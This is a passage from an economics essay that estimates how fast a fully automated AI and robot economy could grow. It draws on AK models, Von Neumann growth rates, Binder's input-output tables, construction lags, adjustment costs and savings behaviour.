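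An economy with enough compute eventually automates all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. The total input to this work is then compute plus human labour, with each worker counted as the amount of compute needed to replace them. As compute grows, the human part becomes negligible, so doubling compute doubles the quantity of every bottleneck task, and output grows at the same rate as compute. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If AI also does science, output grows faster than compute, by a margin that depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

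Restrepo's model takes the growth rate of compute as given and leaves out the saving and construction needed to achieve it. To account for physical work, he assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task requires, and where necessary he treats "compute" as a bundle of computing and energy. But his examples of bottleneck work include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, all of which need a great deal of other physical capital. If the bundle has to include tractors, cranes and turbines, it can't grow as fast as the supply of chips. If compute is taken literally to mean computing alone, the model implies that a 2.6-fold increase in capacity, like last year's, would raise output 2.6-fold once AI could do everything.

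Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that particular tasks limit growth. Their model combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Since the Second World War, computers have become about a hundred billion times faster, while power plants have become modestly more efficient and have limited room to improve further because of thermodynamics. If a superintelligence made most tasks effectively free, the few it could not improve would determine output. Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that production needs physical tasks.

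Doing more of a task can be easy even when the task is hard to improve. If nobody can make a gas turbine much more efficient, for example, a country can still build a second one. Limits on efficiency cap output per unit of capital, and the growth rate then depends on how fast people add more units. Aghion and colleagues recognise that the economy may still end up as an AK model if machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply. Their chapter doesn't examine how long the extra turbines take to build, because in their model a fixed share of output becomes capital without delay.

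They also show that near-complete automation need not make machines scarce. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks done by machines approaches 100%, yet labour keeps about two thirds of income and growth stays steady, because people concentrate on a shrinking set of essential tasks. In a footnote crediting Restrepo, they add that sufficiently rapid automation would reverse the result and make capital the limit.

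By the same reasoning, capital in the table's economy can grow by at most 12% a year with σ = 0.5 and a saving rate of 20%. Automation that concentrates people on fewer tasks has the same effect as having more people. If it raises the effective supply of labour by 8% a year, long-run growth is 8% and labour is the limit. Machines limit growth only if the effective labour supply, manual and cognitive, grows faster than 12% a year.

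### Is proportional growth a knife-edge?

The AK model depends on output rising by exactly 1% when capital rises by 1%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from a US think tank, objects that there is no reason to expect exactly that number. If output rises by even slightly less than 1%, returns to capital diminish and growth from accumulation eventually dies away, while if it rises by slightly more, output accelerates towards infinity. On this view, forecasts of very fast growth follow from an assumption made for mathematical convenience.

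The objection is correct about the infinitely distant future but much weaker about the next fifty years. Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by 0.95%, perhaps because land is fixed, and that technology never improves. In the economy that saves 20% and starts out growing by 12% a year, capital is still growing by 10% a year after about twenty years, when the stock has risen tenfold. It is growing by 8% a year after almost fifty years, when the stock has risen a hundredfold. Growth stops only when the stock is nearly 30 billion times its original size.

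The result depends on how much production relies on inputs that can't be increased. If output rises by 0.8% for each 1% increase in capital, capital growth falls to about 5.5% after the stock's first tenfold rise, and stops once the stock is around 400 times its original size. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, which points to a milder slowdown, though the share going to a hard-to-replace resource could grow as machines multiplied.

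With technical progress, long-run growth rises smoothly as the share of income going to fixed inputs shrinks, so it does not drop abruptly when returns to capital fall just below constant. In the version Trammell and Korinek analyse, land is fixed and earns a constant share of income, and long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by that share. If technology improves by 1% a year and land's share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year indefinitely. Today labour is scarce as well as land. With their capital share of 33%, the scarce inputs earn the other 67%, and dividing 1% by 67% gives growth of 1.5% a year.

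The think tank's essay offers some evidence for diminishing returns. Qatar can bring in almost as many migrant workers as it wants, and an extra worker there adds very little. US research productivity halves every 13 years. The Qatari case shows what happens when labour multiplies and other inputs do not. This is the same limit that today's stock of machines imposes, and we can infer little from it about an economy that is building machines too. Falling research productivity is a real threat to the steady technical progress that the 20% figure depends on. It doesn't affect the fifty-year calculation, which assumed no progress.

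Aghion and colleagues find that with full automation and steadily improving technology, the growth rate keeps rising because each unit of capital produces more every year. In the 12% economy, if output per unit of capital improved by 1% a year, growth would start at nearly 13% and reach about 16% after two decades.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find far more extreme growth in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, production generates data that make machines better at their existing tasks and able to take on new ones, and the data never wear out. When capital can also accumulate, output becomes infinite in a finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, returns to extra data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly.

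The explosion requires output per machine to rise without limit, which is hard to reconcile with the limits of physical equipment. Data from a million stampings can help a press make fewer faulty panels and stop less often, but once it runs without faults at its top speed, more data cannot raise its output. Further gains would require designing and building a faster press.

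## How quickly can industry build more industry?

A machine-tool firm builds a press from steel plate, castings and motors. The mill that rolls the plate needs furnaces and rolling stands, which come from other machine builders, who also need steel. The AK model leaves out these loops. It treats the capital stock as one substance that makes more of itself, and its growth rate depends on a national average in which a house counts as much as a machine tool of the same price. Tracing what each industry needs from the others helps show how fast an automated economy could expand.

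In a 1937 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a theory of the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output (explained in HET Website's *Von Neumann System*). Economists call this rate the Von Neumann growth rate.

### An economy of steel and machines

Imagine an economy that makes only steel and machines and has all the free labour it can use. Making a unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel, and making a machine uses up 0.5 units of steel. Both industries need one machine in place for each unit they make in a year. To begin with, suppose machines never wear out.

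At the fastest rate no steel goes to waste, so the mills make exactly what the two industries use. If S is yearly steel output and M is yearly machine output,

S = 0.2·S + 0.5·M, so S = 0.625·M

Making 1,000 machines a year therefore takes 625 units of steel, and 1,625 machines have to be at work, 1,000 in the machine shops and 625 in the mills. The stock of machines grows at

g = M / (S + M) = 1 / 1.625 = 0.62 a year

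This is a continuous rate. New machines start making more machines as soon as they are finished, so after a year the stock is 85% larger, not 62%, and it doubles in less than 14 months. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate drops to 0.52 a year and doubling takes 16 months.

The economy grows fastest only when its machines are divided in the right proportion between mills and machine shops. If 700 of every 1,000 machines are in the mills, steel piles up unused and the stock of machines grows at just 0.30 a year before wear. If 800 are in the machine shops, the shops run short of steel and the stock grows at 0.32.

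If prices in both industries just cover costs, a machine also earns 62% of its price a year. Von Neumann proved that the growth rate and interest rate are equal in this way in economies with any number of goods.

### The same calculation for hundreds of industries

The bookkeeping for a real economy is the same, with more rows. Whatever an industry makes goes into other firms' materials, new capital, replacements for worn-out capital, household consumption or exports:

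x = A·x + K·(dx/dt) + D·x + c + e

Here x lists every industry's yearly output, and dx/dt is how fast each output is rising. A, K and D are tables. A gives how much of each good every industry uses up per unit of its own output, like the 0.2 and 0.5 units of steel above. K gives how much of each good an industry must hold as capital per unit of yearly output, and D gives how much of that capital it must replace each year. Households take c and foreign buyers take e.

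For the maximum, c and e are zero and every industry grows at the same rate g. That leaves

g·K·x = (I − A − D)·x

where I·x is simply x. The right side is what remains of each good after firms have covered materials and wear. The left side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. When industries all depend on one another, a mathematical result called the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one value of g is compatible with positive output everywhere. Solving the equation gives that rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

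### What the American tables give

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied the equation to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). His table of materials covers 398 industries and comes from the government's 2017 input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. His table of capital combines official estimates of each industry's equipment and structures with a breakdown into about 60 types, from metalworking machinery to warehouses. He added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities that private firms rely on, which brought total capital to roughly $34 trillion.

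He assumed that AI and robots do all the work but that technology does not otherwise change. A robot-run steel mill in his model uses the same ore, electricity and furnaces per tonne as a mill did in 2017.

With free labour and every plant running as it does now, this economy grows at 0.61 a year and doubles in 1.1 years. The match with the steel-and-machines example is a coincidence. The AK formula gives only 0.28 a year for an economy that saves everything, with a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5%. Part of the difference comes from housing, which is included in the ratio of 3 but isn't needed for growth.

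Running plants harder raises the rate further, because each machine then helps make more machines per year. Binder took the possible gains in manufacturing from a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce under different conditions. The table below shows yearly growth rates. "Full production" means that no machine is idle during the hours that plants already staff. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes. "Every hour of the week" allows no stops.

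| Use of plant | Free labour | Robots and compute at expected cost | Robots and compute at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would run its equipment at a rate between emergency and non-stop use, because machines have to cool and cutting tools wear out. At that rate, with free labour, output would double every six to ten months.

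The non-stop figure is the less reliable of the two. The Census survey covers only manufacturing, so for other industries Binder used rougher data such as average weekly hours. He puts construction at 40 hours a week, and much of the jump from 0.85 to 1.38 probably comes from assuming that builders could run their cranes and excavators for all 168 hours. Binder also assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how heavily they are used. He calculates that if wear rose in line with output, the emergency rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower and the non-stop rate about 9 points lower, a small change in either case.

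### The cost of robots and compute

Binder added robots and data centres to the model as two more industries, to account for the steel and machine time needed to build them. He assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly round the clock, replacing about four full-time workers who each earn $70,000 a year. The robot body therefore costs about 10 cents for each dollar of yearly wages it replaces.

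The AI that controls the robots and does the office work runs in data centres. Binder estimates its compute needs using Joe Carlsmith's 2020 figure of 10^15 calculations a second as plausibly enough to match a human brain. An eight-chip server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. On Carlsmith's figure, it replaces around 130 workers, so the data centre costs about 5 cents per dollar of their yearly wages.

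At these prices, automation lowers the growth rate only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 at current use of plant and from 0.85 to 0.79 at emergency use. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a later essay for general readers, Binder (2026) writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. That is hard to reconcile with his own table, in which a tenfold increase cuts the growth rate by more than 40% and lengthens the doubling time at current use from 1.2 years to 2.1.

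The tenfold case, $300,000 rather than $30,000, is also close to current prices. Binder reports that humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500. He expects mass production to lower the price because a humanoid uses much the same parts as a car, which seems reasonable for the body. He also regards humanoids as a costly way to automate, since a self-driving lorry, for example, doesn't need a robot driver.

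The compute estimate is far less certain, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took a hundred times the central amount of compute, each dollar of yearly wages would require about $5 of data centre, and a rough extrapolation from the table puts growth at current use below 0.2 a year. In a reply to a reader, Binder, who posts as djbinder, accepted that if AI needed a thousand times as much compute as he assumes, this could be a strong drag on growth, but he expected it to be short-lived because AI keeps getting cheaper. The 13-fold yearly fall in price that Roodman and Bye measured would offset a hundredfold increase in compute in under two years. Their figure is for benchmark questions, however, and the cost of running a robot on a building site may not fall as fast.

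### Which industries would have to expand

The fastest-growing economy is very different from the present one. If robots and compute are at their expected cost, Binder's equation gives the following shares of output.

| Industry | Multiple of today's share | Share at maximum growth | Share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 | 17.1% | 1.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 | 6.4% | 1.0% |
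| Electronics | 5.8 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Construction | 4.1 | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

Construction, machinery, metals, electronics and vehicles make up about a tenth of US output today and would make up 62% of it at maximum growth. Machinery has to expand most, because every other industry needs it and the US now makes so little of it. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because they are calculated at present prices, which would change greatly during such growth.

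Robots and data centres together take less than 2% of output. The data-centre share covers only running the centres, and the chips inside them fall under electronics. Both shares depend on the compute estimate.

Binder concludes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast this economy could grow. By the same logic, a failure to automate welding, crane work or electrical installation would slow growth substantially, because construction and machinery alone account for more than a third of output.

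### Checks against other data

The United States might have unusually favourable production methods, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The data are coarser, covering 45 industries instead of 398. He excluded Ireland, where multinationals book profits that have little to do with local factories, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look faulty. Results for the remaining countries range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The US figure on the same data is also 0.54, about 11% below the result from the detailed tables.

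So American industry is not exceptional, but the range across countries is suspiciously wide. Germany is a leading maker of machine tools, and its factories use much the same technology as French ones, yet its industry would supposedly take 1.8 years to double, compared with 1.0 for France. Differences in how statistical offices value old buildings and equipment could account for as much of that gap as differences in production. If so, the rate for any one country could easily be wrong by a third. Even doubling every 1.8 years, though, would be far faster growth than any large economy has ever sustained.

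The comparison omits China, the world's largest manufacturer. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he could not find detailed enough tables for developing countries. He suspects these countries would show faster growth, because their production methods use more labour and less capital.

Two estimates made by quite different methods are close to Binder's. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) tentatively puts the doubling time of self-replicating robots on the order of a year, and an engineer commenting on Part 3 estimated about a year for a machine shop that copies itself. Both calculations are cruder than Binder's, but they do not use national accounts, so an error in his capital data would not affect them.

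### A maximum for a rebuilt economy

These rates assume an economy that already has the mix of industries in the table and gives none of its output to households, so they are not forecasts. Reaching that mix from today's would take years. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

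Growth in the steel-and-machines economy depends heavily on reinvestment. Suppose a tenth of the machines wear out each year and households take four fifths of the new ones. The remaining fifth adds 12% to the stock each year and wear removes 10%, so the economy grows by about 2% a year even though labour is free. Binder explains the slow growth of the present economy in much the same way. People consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

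He expects this to change because extra factories would no longer stand empty for lack of workers, and because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals. He estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. His expectations about investors and governments are reasonable, but input-output tables contain no evidence for them.

Like Binder, economists who work with standard growth models expect full automation to raise growth. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if production were fully automated, so that machines could replicate themselves, even if people still did the research. Binder goes further and argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. This argument holds only if the owners of automated industry also choose to reinvest much more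 than people do today.

Full automation includes manual work, and a few tasks might be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The argument works if most people can learn the remaining task quickly. If that task were repairing high-voltage equipment, training would take up much of those four years, and workers would run short well before production had grown 20-fold.

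### Fixed recipes and old machines

Binder's model assumes that each industry's inputs rise in proportion to its output. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, made the same assumption when he used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that production methods stay stable over five years of ordinary change, but weaker evidence that they would do so in an economy where machinery's share of output rises 16-fold.

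Actual growth could be faster or slower than this estimate. Firms chose their 2017 methods when labour was expensive, and robots do not need driver's cabs or offices, so a redesigned economy could probably grow faster. But such a large expansion would exhaust cheap oil and force miners to use poorer ores, and builders would have to wait for new plants to start producing.

Binder measures capital by its net value, meaning its value after depreciation. If a ten-year-old press has lost half its value but still stamps as many panels as a new one, the accounts understate what it costs to build a second press shop. In the steel-and-machines economy, needing twice as much new equipment as the accounts show would cut growth before wear from 0.62 to 0.31. The true effect would be smaller, because many old machines produce less than new ones and because new machines would not need replacing for years.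 Still, an economy growing this fast would consist almost entirely of new equipment, so the cost of equipment when new matters more than its average value on the books.

The model also leaves out foreign trade. This is correct for the world as a whole, and a single country could grow faster than its own tables imply by importing machinery. But American accounts describe only what American firms produce. When the United States imports something it does not make, the model assumes that domestic industry can produce it using the methods of the nearest American equivalent.

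### Chips inside a larger sector

The data on the 398 industries are more detailed for materials than for capital. Official capital figures exist for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gave each detailed industry the capital needs of its broad group. As a result, a chip plant is treated as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than a company that assembles computers. Averaging across industries can also understate growth. The US rate is 11% lower in the 45-industry data, which Binder attributes to merging industries that need little capital with ones that need a lot. If an essential product needs a lot of capital, averaging overstates growth instead.

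One reader on the forum LessWrong, where Binder posted the series, had expected doubling the production of advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times. He added that he had not studied this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". The reader was not convinced that extra spending could speed up such a large expansion of such a complex industry.

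Chips make up a small share of total capital, but they could still limit growth. In Binder's equation, a small industry has little effect on growth as long as it can expand like the others once it has the materials and equipment. If it can't, and every robot needs its product, the whole economy has to slow to that industry's pace or find a substitute.

Existing studies of chip making do not test full automation. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, found that a shortage of skilled people would limit manufacturing capacity over the decade to 2034, though they considered a significant expansion plausible. Full automation would remove that shortage. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that equipment from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, would remain a limit even if AI did all the engineering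 and planning. But it considers a world without humanoid robots, in which people still have to assemble those machines.

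## How long would the change from today's economy take?

Machinery and metals make up a far larger share of the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* than of the American economy today. If full automation arrived tomorrow, the United States would have plenty of houses, shops and hospitals but very few factories that make machine tools. Those buildings can't be used to make steel plate, and robots couldn't run new presses until the presses were built. At first, growth would depend on how quickly a few small industries could expand and then equip the rest.

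### Growing from a seed

Binder has modelled this change too, and his simplest calculation has only two parts. The existing economy stays the same size and hands over a share f of its GDP each year to a new sector of robot-run factories. The new sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the Von Neumann rate g, so its capital K changes by

dK/dt = g·K + f·Y

where Y is the existing economy's yearly output. If v is the capital-output ratio, the new sector catches up with the old one, and total output has doubled, after

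T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g·v/f)

With a growth rate g of 0.6 a year, v at 3 and a seed of 13% of GDP, the change takes about 4.5 years. With a seed of 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. That is less than three times as long for a seed 130 times smaller, because most of the new sector's growth comes from its own output. The result depends more on the growth rate. At g = 0.3, the change takes almost seven years even with the 13% seed.

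Two of these inputs are questionable. The 13% is roughly everything the United States spends on buildings, equipment and housing, and much of that spending replaces things that have worn out. If all of it went to robot factories, the existing economy would shrink. Using the full 13% therefore makes the estimate too short, while the capital-output ratio of 3 makes it too long. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year from its own output has to produce at least 0.6 a year for each unit of capital, which means a ratio of 1.7 or less. With half the seed and a ratio of 1.7, the change would take 4.7 years, so the two errors nearly cancel.

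### Rebuilding 71 industries

A fuller version of the model covers 71 industries, each limited by its existing plant and by what the other industries can supply. An imaginary planner decides how hard to run each industry and where to add capacity, while people keep consuming exactly what they consume today and the trade balance stays fixed. The planner's final goal hardly affects the early years. Under the turnpike theorem, a planner with a long horizon does best to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and turn to the final goal near the end, much as a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

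Machinery and metals double within months in this model because they start small. Utilities grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. Everything else needs energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants run as much as they do now, energy output doubles after 4.3 years, again 1.9 years later, and a third time 1.5 years after that. If every plant runs at the emergency rate, day and night, the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The later doublings are faster because the economy by then has most of the machine builders it needs.

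Scrapping existing buildings and equipment would save little time. The country has about $50 trillion of them, and in one version the planner can tear any of them down and reuse the parts. Even with an unrealistically high rate of recovery, this brings the first doubling forward by a few months at most, because people are still using most of those assets and the parts of a house are of little use in a steel mill.

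The estimate of 2.4 years is probably too short. A planner who knows the right mix of industries in advance will complete the change sooner than investors who have to discover it. Running every plant day and night also takes workers. The model has almost no robots at the start and passes 20 million only around the fourth year, so until then people would have to fill many of the extra shifts. Binder thinks more people might well work in factories while the boom lasted, and AI would have freed many of them from office jobs, though they would need training. On the other hand, firms may have built many more machine shops and power plants by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the change.

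### Half-built factories

Both sets of figures leave out construction lag, the time between committing materials to a new asset and the asset's first useful output. During that time, the steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. The loss is small in an economy that grows by 3% a year, but large in one that doubles every year, because the same steel could have gone into machines that were already making more machines.

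A single formula shows the effect. If the lag is L years, the capital that comes into use today is what the economy produced L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). If r is the growth rate without any lag, the actual rate g has to satisfy

g = r·e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because faster growth increases the loss from waiting, which in turn slows growth. The table gives yearly growth rates for two values of r.

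| Lag | r = 0.8 | r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| One year | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Two years | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Five years | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Doubling the productivity of factories doubles the growth rate if new factories can be built instantly, but raises it by less than 50% if they take two years to build. When construction is slow compared with the economy's doubling time, faster construction raises growth much more than better machines do.

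*The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that builders commit materials gradually until just before the factory opens, so the average lag between committing materials and opening is about half the construction time. The two-year row therefore corresponds to projects that take about four years to build. Most factories take one or two years, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

Binder added lags to his full set of industries, with robots and data centres at their expected cost and plants running at emergency levels. The maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.58 if both structures and equipment have a half-year lag. It falls to 0.49 if structures have a two-year lag and equipment has none. In a later version, he gave each industry its own lag, assumed the fastest construction yet demonstrated, and got 0.68. Some delay remains even at that speed, because concrete has to harden,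 furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip plant needs long adjustment before most of its chips work.

That version leaves out the time orders spend waiting in a queue. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one. Excluding the queue makes sense if transformer manufacturers expand as fast as their customers. In the first years of a boom, manufacturers would not yet have caught up, and a new power station would stand idle until its transformer arrived, however quickly the rest was built.

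Lags reduce growth much less when growth is moderate. In the AK economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a savings rate of 20%, a one-year lag lowers growth from about 12% to 10%. In the most extreme case for that model, with an elasticity of 0.7 and a savings rate of 40%, the same lag lowers growth from 108% to 58%.

Binder combined lags with limits on saving to estimate how long the change from today's economy would take. The next table shows how many years energy output takes to double for the first time when plants run at emergency use. The savings rate includes spending on replacements, and the estimates assume that nobody consumes less than today.

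| Highest savings rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

He considers four to five years the most plausible range. With half of output saved and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. With 30% saved and a one-year lag, energy output takes more than ten years to reach four times its present level.

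All of these figures depend on running plants day and night. If plants run only as many hours as they do now, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without lags or limits on saving, and adding the same delays would lengthen it to roughly six or seven years. Either way, an economy that could eventually double every year or two would spend most of its first decade reaching that pace.

### When haste costs more

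In a boom, building faster also becomes more expensive. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers at first, so that physical goods would become dearer before they became cheaper. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, represents this with adjustment costs. For capital other than compute, adding an amount i to a stock K within a year costs

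i + a·i²/(2K)

with a set at one year. Adding 10% to the stock costs 5% more than the ordinary price, and doubling it costs 50% more. The formula for compute is much steeper. Adding 10% costs a third more than the ordinary price, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. The model's developers chose the steep formula because chip makers depend on specialised equipment and materials, and because a new chip plant typically takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production.

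Recent experience suggests that the compute formula overstates how sharply costs rise as growth speeds up. The formula implies that the 2.6-fold growth of AI computing capacity in the year to November 2026 would have cost about 24 times the ordinary price of the hardware, which is hard to reconcile with Roodman and Bye's finding that compute has been getting cheaper.

The formula for other capital may understate the loss from rapid investment. Estimates of *a* from British data for 1970 to 2000 range from one to three years, and *GATE* uses one year. Other studies have found values from 0.1 to 10, all from economies growing far more slowly than those *GATE* models. The paper also gives a loss of around 70% when a year's investment equals the whole capital stock, but the formula implies 27%.

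In the AK economy, these costs have much the same effect as a lag. If *a* is one year, growth of 12% falls to 10.5% and growth of 108% falls to 76%. If *a* is three years, the rates fall to 9% and 55%. Slow building therefore reduces moderate growth modestly and can halve extreme growth, whether it is modelled as a delay or as a cost.

Growth still accelerates rapidly in GATE itself. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a result that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls far too aggressive to be plausible. GATE's developers responded with optional additions to the model. By default, a planner who knows the future does all the investing, but one of the additions makes investors uncertain about how far automation will go.

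### Who would save enough?

The 71-industry model, in its basic form, holds consumption at today's level. The share of output saved therefore passes 60% within two years and approaches 90% within four, while people who could be several times richer live as they did before. Binder doesn't expect any real economy to behave like this.

He also calculated how fast the economy would grow if households chose their own savings by the standard rule for patient savers. After allowing for lags and for more expensive raw materials and energy, the maximum growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is 0.59 a year at emergency use, which doubles the economy every 1.2 years. When households choose their savings, the rate falls to 0.32 and doubling takes 2.2 years.

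Those results correspond to a discount rate of about 10% a year and an η, the preference for steady consumption, of about 1.5. Binder cites estimates of η between 1 and 2, but GATE allows values from 1 to 6. At η = 4, the same rule would give growth of only about 0.12 a year, and doubling would take almost six years. The growth rate of an automated economy could therefore depend as much on people's willingness to delay consumption as on its industrial capacity.

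Rivalry between countries might lead them to invest more, even if households are impatient to consume. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one of them reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces more than twice as much as the other. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. A government that feared falling behind could use taxes to force a higher savings rate than households would choose.

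Fear of conflict can also reduce investment. A company has less reason to build a factory if it expects a war to destroy the factory or a hostile government to seize it. In the savings rule, such risks raise the discount rate and lower growth. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to expect heavy investment by governments, and a weaker one to expect it from private owners.

### Finding buyers

Private owners also need customers. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that forecasts of very fast growth assume, among other things, that somebody will buy the output and that firms will invest to produce it. They accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, but partly because of these assumptions, they think 4% to 5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

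*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* uses an island economy that produces fish and coconuts to illustrate the problem. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines' owners want only 200 fish and coconuts between them, although the machines could supply 10,000, so most of the machines stand idle and nobody has a reason to build more.

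The example assumes that the owners already have all they want. Real owners might want bigger houses, private spacecraft or more data centres, and they could also sell machines to one another. At the maximum growth rate, nearly all output goes to other firms as materials and equipment. But a firm that buys a press expects to sell what the press makes, so even a long chain of these purchases depends on somebody wanting the final product.

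Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is plenty of unmet need. But people can buy only what they can afford, and full automation would take away most people's wages. Governments could restore their spending power by taxing owners of capital and paying everyone an income, or could buy the output themselves, as they would in an arms race. The objection is therefore strong against an investment boom sustained by markets alone, but much weaker if governments redistribute income or do the buying.

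### Waiting for permission

Binder's figure of 0.68 a year, which uses a separate lag for each industry, assumes that permits take no time. How much permit delays would slow growth depends on when they occur.

Waiting for a permit adds nothing to the construction lag, because a company that is still waiting has not yet committed any steel. Companies could keep expanding at the same rate if they applied far enough ahead. But in an economy growing at 0.6 a year with permits that take three years, the applications pending at any moment would have to cover five times as much plant as the whole country already had. AI could do the cognitive labour of reading and writing the documents, but it couldn't shorten a public consultation or an appeal period whose length the law sets.

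Few projects would already be approved at the beginning. If every new site needed a permit that took three years to get, the first doubling would take seven or eight years instead of four or five. The delay would be shorter if companies could expand on sites they already had.

Waiting at the end of a project slows growth more, because by then all the capital is in place. Suppose a finished factory stands idle for a year until an inspector approves it or the grid operator connects it. With r at 0.8, the lag rises from half a year to a year and a half, and growth drops from 0.59 to 0.42 a year.

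Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one. He argues that if one American state kept robots out, the factories would go to another state, and if the United States kept them out while China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. The headline estimate in Moorhouse's interview with him is that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. The calculation with a two-year lag on structures gives that estimate some support, since the economy still doubles in about 17 months.

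Competition between places works best for factories, which can go almost anywhere with power and transport. It helps less with mines and transmission lines, which need particular land. A permissive country would also need machinery, and if the main exporters restricted sales, it would have to start with whatever machine builders it already had.

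## How fast has capital caught up in the past?

Economies have had a surplus of human labour before. *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954) tries to explain how poor countries become rich, starting with places such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, where farms, docks and market stalls had far more people than they could use. Factory owners could hire almost anyone at a fixed wage, usually at least 30% above what people earned on the family farm, so growth depended on the number of factories. Owners put part of their profits into new factories, which employed more people and earned more profit. The return on capital did not have to fall, because owners could hire workers for every new machine at the same wage.

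This is the AK economy with farm workers in place of robots. In an example of Lewis's, employing 1% more people takes investment of 3% of national income, so a country that invests 12%, after replacing worn-out capital, can raise employment by 4% a year. Few poor countries invested that much. Lewis thought the central problem of development was how a country that saves 4% or 5% of its income comes to save 12% to 15%. His answer was that profits grow faster than other incomes, and that the people who receive profits do nearly all the saving. An economy in which machines replaced wage earners would also shift income toward profits.

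Lewis's surplus farm workers, though, could produce capital almost directly. He pointed out that people with simple tools can build roads, irrigation channels and railway tunnels, and that construction makes up as much as 50% or 60% of investment even in industrial countries. AI can't do this work until somebody builds machines for it to control.

Lewis called skilled labour a "quasi-bottleneck" because training would soon relieve a shortage of welders or engineers if the capital was available. AI could relieve a shortage of engineers even sooner, which would leave what he called the "real bottlenecks", capital and natural resources.

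### Immigration to Israel

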